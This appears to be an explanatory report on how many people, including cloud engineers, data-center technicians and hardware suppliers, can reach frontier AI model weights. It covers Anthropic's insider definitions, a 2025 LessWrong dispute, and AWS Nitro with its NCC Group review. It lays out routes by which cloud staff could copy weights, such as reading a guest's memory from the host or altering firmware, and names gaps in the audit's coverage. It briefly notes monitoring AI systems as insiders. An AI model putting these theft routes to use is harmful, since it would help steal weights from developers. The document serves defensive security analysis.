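# Cloud, data-center and hardware-supplier staff in counts of who can reach frontier AI model weights

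## What a weight-access count is and where the weights are held

A weight-access count is a stated number of people who can reach an AI model's weights, under some definition of "reach". The weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement. For a company such as Anthropic (maker of Claude) or OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), the count roughly indicates how many people could leak a model or help someone else steal it.

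Experts disagree about how many people can safely have access to model weights. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organization, consulted more than thirty security and AI specialists for a report on protecting weights from theft. They broadly agreed that insiders are a serious source of risk. Some held that no model is secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

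A developer's count of who can reach its model weights normally covers its own staff. But the weights are also held on machines that cloud companies own and repair, and those machines contain chips and low-level software from other firms. Staff at these companies might belong in the count too.

### Why a copy is enough

A language model is a very large calculation that turns text into more text. Its architecture determines which numbers get multiplied by which and in what order. Training sets the model's numbers, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the output improves. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights hold the result of that spending.

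Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense. RAND lists only two other things the thief needs, which are the model's architecture and computing power for inference, the running of a finished model. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, many more employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The developer's usage monitoring and account bans don't apply to the stolen copy, because they operate on the developer's service.

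Frontier models run to terabytes, which gives some protection because a bulk copy takes time and shows up in network traffic. But the raw size overstates this protection. RAND points out that a version with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which is made up of many sub-networks, only some of which are active at a time.

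Counting the people who can reach a model's weights makes sense because a developer can keep the weights on a limited set of secured servers. If it knows which servers these are, it can at least ask who gets near them. A later RAND report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which spread through documents and conversations and can leak from an overheard remark.

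### From the training cluster to the inference server

For example, Anthropic said in an April 2026 announcement that it uses over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its models, and called Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary training and cloud provider. Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on two other kinds of chip, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs.

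During training, the weights are held in the memory of many chips at once and change at every step. Anthropic's engineers write the training code and start the run. On the Amazon part of the fleet, the people who look after the servers, the network and the building work for Amazon or its contractors.

The training software writes the weights to storage periodically during training and again at the end. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February review of the catastrophic risks from its models, describes a security control that blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. This implies that weights are kept in ordinary cloud storage inside the perimeter, most likely on disks that a cloud company owns and its staff replace when they fail. RAND sorts defenses into five security levels, and from the second level up it calls for at least 256-bit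 encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a separate key management system. A technician who steals an encrypted disk can't use the weights on it without the key.

To run inference, a server fetches the weights, decrypts them and loads them into its chips' memory, where they stay for as long as the server answers requests. Ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so the encryption that protected the weights on disk no longer protects them. A popular model needs many servers, often in several countries, so there are many unencrypted copies.

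The contract determines who employs the people who run an inference server. In a managed model service, the cloud provider runs the developer's model for customers, and the provider's engineers operate the software that loads the weights. With bare metal, the developer rents whole servers and controls everything from the operating system up, while the provider keeps control of the building and the physical machine. Under either arrangement, the server also runs firmware, which is low-level software built into the chips and boards. Firmware starts before the operating system and keeps running beneath it, and the people who write it usually work for a hardware supplier.

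### Where Anthropic serves its models

An appendix to the Risk Report lists Anthropic's models and the "surfaces" on which each is available. Bedrock is Amazon's platform for AI models, Vertex is Google's, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud.

| Models | Surfaces that Anthropic lists, February 2026 | Outside companies named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older commercial models | Bedrock, Vertex, Azure, Anthropic's own service | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
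| Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers | AWS Secret Cloud, AWS Top Secret Cloud | Amazon |
| Other fine-tuned models | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock | Amazon |
| Internal models | Internal use only | None |
| Small models for narrow jobs, such as spotting misuse | "Variety of surfaces" | Not specified |

The right-hand column lists the surfaces through which customers use the model, not who holds the weights. The cloud company may run the model itself, or it may only handle the login and billing while the developer runs the model elsewhere. One company's name can also cover more than one arrangement. For example, in April Anthropic announced a "Claude Platform on AWS" to sit alongside Bedrock in the same cloud.

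The entry for Anthropic's own service, by contrast, obscures the role of outside companies. Anthropic operates the service but doesn't necessarily own the machines it runs on, and because it trains and serves its models on a million Amazon chips, it clearly relies on Amazon's data centers for much of the work. The "internal" models may well have outside technicians too, even though they have no outside customers.

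Users of Claude Gov must hold at least a Secret clearance and work from accredited networks, and Anthropic says that it doesn't currently monitor how they use Claude Gov. The clearance rule in the appendix concerns users, and a count of users would miss the people who run Amazon's classified clouds.

The inventory also covers only one point in time, and the number of companies behind Claude has probably grown since. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August. After Anthropic's funding round of May 2026, Converge Digest, a trade publication, described computing capacity that included smaller independent cloud firms, capacity leased from a competitor and Anthropic's own custom builds. Each of these adds an employer, except perhaps the custom builds, which still need contractors and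 parts.

Anthropic isn't unusual in sharing weights with a partner. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside the company and "our technology partner Microsoft". The statement can be read as reassurance that distribution is limited, but also as including a whole second company among those allowed to hold the weights.

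### The outside staff

Three kinds of worker from other companies work along this path. Cloud engineers, including the site reliability engineers (SREs) who keep production systems running, operate the provider's software and may hold administrative rights over the machines. Data-center technicians install, repair and remove the physical servers. Supplier staff design the chips, boards and firmware, or write the updates for them. What these people could do with their position varies a lot, even within one job title.

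Confidential computing is the main technical attempt to make the position of cloud and data-center staff matter less. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a "trusted execution environment", that keeps data encrypted in memory and inaccessible to the machine's operator during use. For weights, RAND wants the decryption key to originate inside that area and never leave it, and wants the area to run only audited, signed code that can output nothing but the model's answers. Through a feature called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature before trusting the machine with secrets. A developer could, in principle, withhold the key from a server with altered software. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favored the approach, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024, and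 the GPU versions available then did not protect against physical attacks. Anyone who relies on it also has to trust the company that made the chip.

### The four parts of a count

A number like "50 people have access to the weights" is incomplete until someone fixes four things.

The first is which copies of the weights the count covers. RAND considers five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and deployment on another organization's premises. A count limited to the training cluster leaves out people who have access only in the other four. Developers may also limit a count to their more dangerous models. Anthropic requires its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Haiku 4.5, so a count of people with access to ASL-3 weights could leave out those who handle only Haiku.

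A count also depends on whether it includes only the developer's employees or contractors and other companies' staff as well. Whether outside staff are "insiders" is disputed. The controls that a developer publishes tend to focus on its own people. For instance, Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve requests for access to weights refers to a second "employee".

A count also needs a definition of reaching the weights. RAND's third security level allows up to 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights with a limit on output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Depending on the definition, an organization at all three caps could accurately report 20, 50 or 100 people, or 170 if the groups don't overlap. The level also bars third-party services from having access to the weights, but it lets a developer store them with a cloud provider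 on a network reserved for sensitive data. These two rules are consistent only if storing the weights on a company's machines doesn't count as giving that company access.

Finally, a count depends on the period it covers. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended a design in which nobody has standing access to critical production systems, and each person must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Under that design, the number of people with access at a given moment might be zero. The number who had access at some time in the past year could be large, and the number entitled to request it could be even larger.

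People can have authorized or effective access to model weights. Authorized access is permission from the developer or its partner to read or use the weights. Effective access is the practical ability to obtain usable weights, with or without permission. A person can have either kind without the other. RAND suggests that a developer could let approved researchers run any code they like on the weights but limit each researcher's output to one gigabyte a month. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need 1,000 months, or over eighty years. Reducing the weights from 16 bits each to 4 would cut that to about twenty years. That researcher has authorized access but very little effective access. An administrator who controls the machine that decrypts the weights, but has no permission to open them, has effective access without authorized access.

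In a hypothetical example, a developer runs one model partly on servers it rents and partly in a managed service at a cloud company. At the developer, 20 employees have permission to copy the weights, and another 15 engineers have no such permission but could get a copy through the systems they administer. At the cloud company, 5 people have permission, and 60 more could get a copy without it.

| Who could copy the weights today | Developer's employees | Developer and cloud company |
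|---|---|---|
| Authorized access | 20 | 25 |
| Authorized or effective access | 35 | 100 |

The count also depends on the period it covers. If one of the 20 authorized employees leaves the group each month and is replaced, the count for a full year is 32, though no more than 20 people are authorized on any day. The count can also fall if it covers fewer copies of the weights. If 8 of the 20 have permission only for the managed service, a count for the developer's own servers is 12.

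In the table, adding the cloud company's staff raises the count by 5, and adding people who could get a copy without permission raises it by 15. Making both changes raises it by 80, because that also brings in the 60 cloud workers who could get a copy without permission. A developer could make either change alone, in good faith, and still leave out this group, which is the largest.

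## What developers publish and whom they call an insider

In the weight-security sections of its May 2025 safeguards report and February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic doesn't say how many people can access its model weights. It describes how its employees get permission to use the weights and defines the kind of insider it doesn't promise to stop. In November 2025, that definition set off a public argument about whether someone who works for Google or Amazon can be an Anthropic "insider". Participants' rough guesses at how many people this question involved ranged from tens to 3,000.

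### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) with Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The only staffing figure in the section on weight security is that 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside the 5–10% the company had expected to need. Readers can't work out from this figure how many people can reach the weights, because some security staff won't have access and many researchers outside the security team will need it.

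The same section describes "two-party control", the system through which employees get access. It applies the coworker approval and time limit that Anthropic recommended in 2023, and also requires a physical security key. The system almost certainly records requests, so Anthropic could probably count the employees who had access in any given month. That count would still leave out outside staff, because the rule covers "any employee" who needs the weights. A technician who replaces a faulty board in an Amazon data center, for example, presumably doesn't file a request with Anthropic.

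The February 2026 Risk Report also describes this control, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it redacted some content for public safety. The missing text could be a headcount, a weakness in the control or something else.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. Its appendix on weight security lists ten controls, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six without identifying which, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that weight security was still at ASL-3 even though Anthropic now had an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", whose theft he thought would be extremely bad. Neither account mentions how many people can reach the weights.

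In August Anthropic did publish a number for a different group of outside workers, those at the vendors that supply human feedback on its models. For eleven months, traffic from these vendors had run without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people were involved, according to rud.is, which notes that only the vendors had vetted them. These people could send prompts to the models, which is much less access than having the weights. Still, Anthropic could roughly estimate the size of a large outside workforce after a problem occurred.

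OpenAI's 2023 assurance about weights, which made an exception for Microsoft, named a company and gave no number of people either.

### The 2025 definition

The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the month Opus 4 came out, and Anthropic reprinted the relevant standard in an appendix to the ASL-3 report. The standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

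In a footnote to "internal employees," Anthropic limits its promise of robust controls under ASL-3 to "basic" insider risk. It defines a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders whom a state has compromised or "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

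The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access to the weights rather than skill. A new hire who can request an hour's access is a sophisticated insider, while a brilliant security engineer with no access is a basic one. The employees a weight-access count would list are therefore the same ones ASL-3 includes no commitment to stop.

The definition also depends on two words that Anthropic left open, "access" and "insider". Access to an inference server, which processes model weights, could mean logging in to it, holding a permission or being physically able to open it. If "insider" covers only Anthropic's people, the standard requires Anthropic to be well protected against an Amazon engineer, as against any other potential thief. If it also covers partners' people, the same engineer may count as a sophisticated insider and so fall outside that requirement.

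Other parts of the ASL-3 report support the narrower reading. The definitions are in a footnote about "internal employees". Anthropic's list of attack routes puts attacks on cloud providers under "supply chain", separate from the threat from employees. Under physical attacks, the list mentions office break-ins and the coercion of employees but not data centers. However, Anthropic also says its partners must have their own insider threat protections, which treats a cloud company's staff as insiders at that company rather than at Anthropic.

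### The exchange of November 2025

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic there in a post published on the day that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a partnership to host Claude in Microsoft's data centers. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has an argument with four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be robust against corporate espionage teams. It made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
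2. Judging by the many regions where customers can use Claude, copies of the weights are in a large number of those companies' ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights. It could alter the access logs, or send a newly requested server to a different machine, and Anthropic would have little means of checking.
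4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

If all four steps are right, Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Other commenters disputed the fourth, a technical claim about physical access. The third is partly a claim about what Anthropic can see, and Habryka presented it as a guess, calling it "quite unlikely" that the company had cameras or tamper-proof logs at every site.

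Habryka complained that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written commitment, though he didn't think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier, and Zach Stein-Perlman had raised the issue publicly before that.

He anticipated two defenses. The first was that Amazon and Google were among the ten or so extremely capable groups that the policy excludes. He replied that the theft wouldn't need the novel attacks that define those groups, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten. The second was that cloud employees are insiders. He replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

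Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and has made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly by email that the May 14 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concerns in the post, and also made some short comments off the record.

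These two answers are consistent if Anthropic applies the same standard in every environment, including the clouds, and that standard excludes this attacker everywhere. In that case, a customer can't tell from "ASL-3 protections in all environments" whether the host itself could take the weights.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made the second point openly, saying that Habryka's scenario was out of scope for the RSP and that the May 14 update made this clear. He also doubted the scenario itself, because he didn't think cloud companies had executive-backed teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would go along with it at current capability levels. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%.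 He gave no calculation for either figure, but they show that he and Karnofsky disagreed more about what the policy had promised than about whether the theft was likely.

Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading led to absurd results. If executives at a partner are sophisticated insiders, he argued, then Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a competing tech company, ask for a promise not to misuse them, and still comply with its policy. He suggested, in order of preference, that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major compute providers, stop using the word "insider" for this group, or at least define the word.

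### How CISA and RAND use the word

Karnofsky defended his reading by searching the web for "insider risk" and linking to the first authoritative-looking result, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff who hold a badge. The definition supports Karnofsky to the extent that an insider doesn't have to be an employee.

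CISA defines an insider relative to a particular organization. An Amazon technician with an Amazon badge is clearly an Amazon insider. Whether the same technician is also an Anthropic insider depends on whether Anthropic's resource is the rented server, which the technician is authorized to touch, or the weights on it, which the technician almost certainly isn't authorized to read. CISA's page doesn't settle this, because it wasn't written for a case in which one company's most valuable asset sits inside another company's equipment.

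Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 report for each use of "insider". One sentence describes a goal of RAND's third security level as reducing insider threats "(e.g., company employees)", and the "e.g." suggests that there are other kinds of insider. The commenter found that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else it discusses insider threats.

CISA's use of "insider" leans toward Karnofsky's, and RAND's leans mostly toward Habryka's. Neither source is a good reason to assume that Anthropic's policy counts cloud technicians as insiders.

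Karnofsky also argued, independently of usage, that people with authorized access form a natural category, because it's hard to secure anything against them and because the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. The second reason applies well to Anthropic's employees but less well to partners' staff, because the partner hires and vets them and Anthropic can only influence that from outside. Karnofsky also said his view was influenced by the threat that worried him most at that capability level, which was individual terrorists or small groups of them. For that threat, security that stops most opportunistic thieves is enough, and a disloyal executive at Google hardly matters.

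Habryka answered that he had talked to about five to fifteen people, many with some cybersecurity background, and that he was confident Karnofsky's reading was the unusual one. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, which agreed with him. Chatbots aren't authorities on what Anthropic meant, but their answers are some evidence of how an ordinary reader would take the text. As Gemini pointed out, the policy's baseline security standard deals with the "supply chain" and the "workforce" separately. Karnofsky wasn't convinced, though he said he wasn't confident either. He promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

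### Authorized access, and the guesses at numbers

To show how much depended on the word "insider", Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered something like 2,000 to 3,000 people. When he and the others he asked had read the policy, they had thought of 50 to 100. The larger group would be 20 to 60 times the size of the smaller one.

Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He thought that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition, and that Anthropic's partners didn't have thousands of people with authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant, since hardly anyone at the partners would have it and a thief wouldn't need it. He pointed out that the policy's wording is "access to systems that process model weights", and that data-center executives have such access because they can more or less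 walk up to the machines.

Karnofsky, who was publicly explaining the policy, then said he had been associating sophisticated insiders with people who have authorized access to the weights themselves. The written definition depends instead on access to systems, and he wrote that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way. An Amazon technician who services inference servers could be a sophisticated insider under the written definition but wouldn't be under Karnofsky's reading.

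The clarification also changed who is exempt. Karnofsky said that he considered partner employees with physical access but no authorization to be in scope, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. On this reading, Anthropic has made a promise about these workers, and Habryka's original charge applies again. Habryka said so, and still thought the protection was unlikely to be real. By his account, Clinton had answered the same charge by pointing to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

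Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at Google, Amazon or Microsoft might have authorized access. He had assumed nobody there was allowed to look at the weights or draw conclusions about the model's architecture. He asked whether a partner's chief executive with authorized access could download Claude to a personal computer without Anthropic considering it a security incident. Karnofsky replied that a theft can be a security incident even if the attacker is out of scope for ASL-3. On reflection, Habryka acknowledged that permission to access weights is different from permission to move them to new machines or to work on them without extensive logging.

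By the end he estimated that "hundreds of people" had the opportunity and motive to gain access to Anthropic's weights, some of them clearly outside the company. In a footnote he reduced this to "maybe only tens", because he didn't know whom Anthropic considered authorized at its partners. He wrote that even tens might not reassure him much if they included the top executives, who have the strongest motive.

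| Group | Guess | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated insiders, as Habryka and those he asked first read the policy | 50–100 | Habryka, reporting their impressions |
| Sophisticated insiders, if partners' staff with access to the systems count | 2,000–3,000 | Habryka, on what Karnofsky's reading implied |
| Partners' staff with authorized access to the weights | Not thousands, and fewer than inside Anthropic | Karnofsky |
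| People with both opportunity and motive to get the weights | "Hundreds", or "maybe only tens" | Habryka, after the clarification |

All of these are guesses, given without a method. Habryka never broke down his figure of 2,000 to 3,000, so it's impossible to tell how many of those people would be technicians, cloud engineers or managers. Karnofsky was also relying on his general impression, but he worked at the company and so was better placed to know roughly how many people it authorizes.

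The guesses conflict less than they seem to because they are about different groups. Suppose 80 Anthropic employees and 30 people at partners are authorized to use the weights, and another 2,400 people at partners can log in to or touch a machine that processes them. Then Habryka's 50 to 100 is right for Anthropic's own staff, his 2,000 to 3,000 is right for everyone with access to the systems, and Karnofsky is right that there are fewer authorized outsiders than authorized insiders. A published count of 80, 110 or 2,510 could be accurate, depending on whom it included. If Karnofsky was right and Habryka's 50 to 100 was about right for Anthropic, fewer than 200 people would be authorized in total.

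The argument ended without agreement. Habryka said he was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with his interpretation, and he offered to bet on it. Neither man was sure the argument was worth continuing.

### The wording in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and published its first Risk Report. The report's two passages on ASL-3 security don't give the clarification Karnofsky had hoped for. In one, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". This could describe one group or two, and it no longer mentions people who can request temporary access. The other passage repeats the 2025 definition, which includes temporary access. Neither passage explains who an insider is or mentions compute providers as an exception, so Anthropic adopted none of Habryka's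 three fixes there. Anthropic still claims protection against corporate espionage, the commitment Habryka started from.

However, Anthropic has changed its reason for the exclusion. In the 2025 policy, it excluded the most capable state and non-state groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026, it said that defending against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers required security investments beyond what it had achieved.

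Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope in August, rud.is reports. It also said that no frontier developer, including itself, met the bar for stopping such attackers. It expected the job to get harder as new computing capacity came online at providers with uneven security maturity. Anthropic was acknowledging that outside companies' security affects how safe the weights are, but the statement doesn't indicate how many of those companies' staff are involved.

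Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses "insider" in a wider sense. It recommends that once AI can automate research and development in key fields, "even malicious employees and other insiders" with the highest levels of access shouldn't be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. "Other insiders" implies that some insiders aren't employees. Anthropic says the controls needed for this would apply to "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive. They clearly cover a contractor hired to work in Anthropic's office. They might also cover a technician employed by a subcontractor of a cloud company that Anthropic pays for computing, but few people would call that technician Anthropic's contractor.

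This wording carries limited weight because it comes from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. The controls also aren't mainly about theft, since they are meant to stop people from getting around the company's rules on using its models as well. In its own plans, Anthropic says it will monitor its AI development for concerning behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". By July 2026, the company explicitly counted its models as insiders but hadn't yet said whether it also counted the staff of the companies whose data centers it uses.

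The same recommendations also bear on Habryka's scenario. Anthropic says that developers who are all bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Google hosts Claude and also builds its own frontier models. If such a regime bound both companies, Anthropic could leave Google out of its threat model without calling Google's employees insiders.

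### Why outside staff drop out

Anthropic hasn't explained why it doesn't count outside staff, but its documents suggest some reasons.

One reason a count might omit cloud staff is its source. If someone at Anthropic were asked for a number, the easiest source would be the two-party control system, which handles requests from employees. Another of the February controls allows only devices that Anthropic manages to authenticate to systems containing weights. A query of these control systems would return Anthropic's people and possibly a few approved outsiders. An engineer at a cloud company whose administrative rights come from that company would never appear, even if no one had decided to leave such people out.

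The scope clauses may also matter, because a company has less reason to count people it doesn't claim to defend against. But the exclusion of sophisticated insiders applies equally to Anthropic's own employees with access, so it would be just as good a reason not to count them. And if Karnofsky's clarification is right, most outside staff aren't excluded, since they have no authorized access. They would be in scope for the defense but still missing from a count of authorized people.

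Confidentiality is another consideration, which Clinton raised when he declined to discuss specific partnerships. Version 3.4 of the RSP says that Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to meet contractual obligations to third parties, among other reasons, and that it wants to protect sensitive details about the organizations it works with. The number of Google engineers who administer servers running Claude could easily be such a detail. Publishing it might also help an attacker decide whom to approach.

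Confidentiality could justify keeping a number out of the public report, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would have no number. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees and, under some conditions, with an outside reviewer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Anthropic could give these readers a figure for outside staff without publishing it. It has also promised to disclose the existence of every redaction and to try to give a brief reason for each. In February, it gave public safety as the reason for the redaction next to two-party control and didn't mention a partner's contract.

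## Cloud engineers who run the machines

A cloud engineer's ability to copy a model's weights depends mainly on which layer of the server the engineer controls. The bottom layer is the chips and boards, with their firmware. Above it, on most rented servers, a hypervisor divides the physical machine (the "host") into virtual machines (the "guests"), each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The serving software, which loads the weights and answers users' requests, runs inside a guest. The weights have to be decrypted there before the model can run, so the engineers who matter most are those who can get into the guest and those who control the host.

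Cloud companies divide this work among site reliability engineers (SREs), support engineers and service teams. Support engineers handle individual customers' problems and sometimes need to look at a customer's systems. Each service team writes and operates one product, such as Amazon's Bedrock.

### What an engineer could do to the server

The simplest route is to log in to the guest with administrative rights. An administrator can usually read the memory of other programs on the same machine, including any decrypted weights. Logging in to the host is nearly as useful on a conventional system, because the hypervisor allocates the guests' memory and can normally read it.

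An engineer who can change the hypervisor or deploy other software to the host doesn't need to log in. A few added lines of code could copy a guest's memory to somewhere the engineer can reach. But there is a record of who wrote the change, and large providers normally require another engineer to review it.

Permission to read storage is worth less. The stored weights should be encrypted, and a different team usually controls the keys.

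Some engineers can only approve a colleague's request for access and can't copy anything alone. This two-person rule works only if the approver checks the reason for the request and isn't involved in a theft.

How many of these routes exist depends on what the developer has rented.

| Arrangement | What the provider's engineers control | Their main routes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Managed model service | Everything, including the serving software | Log in to the guest, or change the serving software |
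| Rented virtual machine | The host, the hypervisor and the storage system | Read the guest's memory from the host, or change the host's software |
| Bare metal | The physical server, its firmware, and the network and storage around it | Change the firmware, or obtain both the stored weights and the key |

Bare-metal servers run without the provider's hypervisor, but the provider is still involved. On Amazon's bare-metal servers, for example, Amazon hardware handles storage and network traffic. The developer also takes on more of the work, so more of its engineers need administrative rights. Moving from a managed service to bare metal could therefore increase the number of the developer's staff who can reach the weights while reducing the number of outsiders who can.

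Amazon's engineers run Claude on Bedrock. But under AWS's service terms, Anthropic processes what customers send to Claude Platform on AWS, and does so "outside of AWS in a location of their choosing". AWS's role in that product includes invoicing. A count of the outside staff behind "Claude on Amazon" would have to treat the two products separately.

### Amazon's claim that operators have no access

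Amazon has made the strongest public claim about its engineers. The claim rests on the Nitro System, which AWS describes as the platform under all the servers launched since early 2018 on EC2, its server-rental service. Nitro has three main parts. The Nitro Cards are Amazon-designed hardware that controls the server and handles its storage and network traffic separately from the main processor. The Nitro Security Chip checks the server's firmware at startup and blocks unauthorized changes to it. The Nitro Hypervisor is deliberately minimal and keeps virtual machines apart. AWS notes that customers don't have to use all three, so it can offer bare-metal servers without the hypervisor.

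AWS says it designed Nitro so that no person or system can log in to a host, read a guest's memory, or read customer data on encrypted storage. Even operators with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through a limited, fixed set of remote commands (administrative APIs). Nitro authenticates and logs each command, and no command returns customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that, in production, Nitro's components wait for commands and return results, and never start outgoing connections.

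Under this design, AWS's engineers can't debug a subtle fault on the machine where it occurred. They have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on special non-production hardware. This makes the claim more believable, because a company that had kept a hidden login for its engineers would have little reason to put up with the inconvenience.

Frontier models run on GPUs and other accelerators, and AWS has extended the claim to these chips. AWSInsider (2024), a trade news site, quotes the company as saying that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to an accelerator on a Nitro server. AWS named its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU server. AWS (2026) repeated the claim in conference slides and said it had also written the restrictions into its service terms.

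AWS's company-wide privacy rule is less absolute. It prohibits staff from remotely accessing customer data unless the customer requests it, or access is needed to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law. AWS's table of covered services lists both EC2 and Bedrock, with the same exceptions. On a Nitro host, the exceptions may make no practical difference, since AWS says its staff have no means of access, even for a good reason. They matter more for services where AWS staff run the software.

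### What NCC Group examined

AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, in late 2022 to review the Nitro claims. A commenter in the 2025 dispute over Anthropic's security policy cited the result as evidence that cloud staff couldn't reach customer data. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, examined seven statements about hosts in production:

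1. No employee can log in to the host.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on it.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
4. No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorization.
6. The system always logs their use.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

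Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven, and found no gap in the design that would undermine them. By their description, an operator receives a digital token that covers only certain commands on certain machines and soon expires. Quotas cap how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so that the damage from a malicious operator would resemble that from a small hardware failure. The design also forbids unlogged activity, emergency procedures for bypassing security, and custom software for a single customer's machine. The ban on custom software matters for weights because a thief would want to alter one developer's servers without touching anyone else's.

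The consultants also judged that the procedures would prevent a malicious person from adding unauthorized functions to the system, even if that person had operator access or worked on developing Nitro at AWS.

This is good evidence about the design. It is much weaker evidence about the machines themselves, because the review consisted mostly of interviews with senior Nitro engineers and of documents that AWS supplied. The consultants didn't run hands-on tests or examine the implementation of specific components in depth, and they said that they couldn't attest that AWS had built the system as designed. They also left out:

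- the hypervisor, the firmware and the software on the Nitro Cards
- the Nitro Cards themselves
- the wider services that control EC2
- physical security

The first exclusion matters because the hypervisor separates one guest's memory from another's. A bug in it could defeat the design without any employee breaking a rule.

None of the seven statements mentions accelerators, so AWS's later claim about GPUs and Trainium chips is backed only by AWS itself. The review also covers a single period, ending in early 2023, and gives no assurance about later technical changes or about AWS departing from policy, by choice or under compulsion.

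### Who owns the account that holds a Bedrock model

Nitro protects a server's renter from its owner. But when Amazon runs a developer's model on Bedrock, the renter is in effect another part of Amazon.

According to the *Data protection* page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in each region where the service operates. The Bedrock service team owns and operates these accounts, and model providers have no access to them. After a provider delivers a model, Bedrock copies the provider's inference and training software into these accounts. The page mentions software rather than weights, but AWS also says that inference takes place only inside Bedrock's own account, so the weights must be loaded there.

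If Anthropic's models were available in 20 regions, 20 accounts would hold them, all managed by a team that Anthropic doesn't employ. Nobody on that team would appear in a count drawn from Anthropic's own access system.

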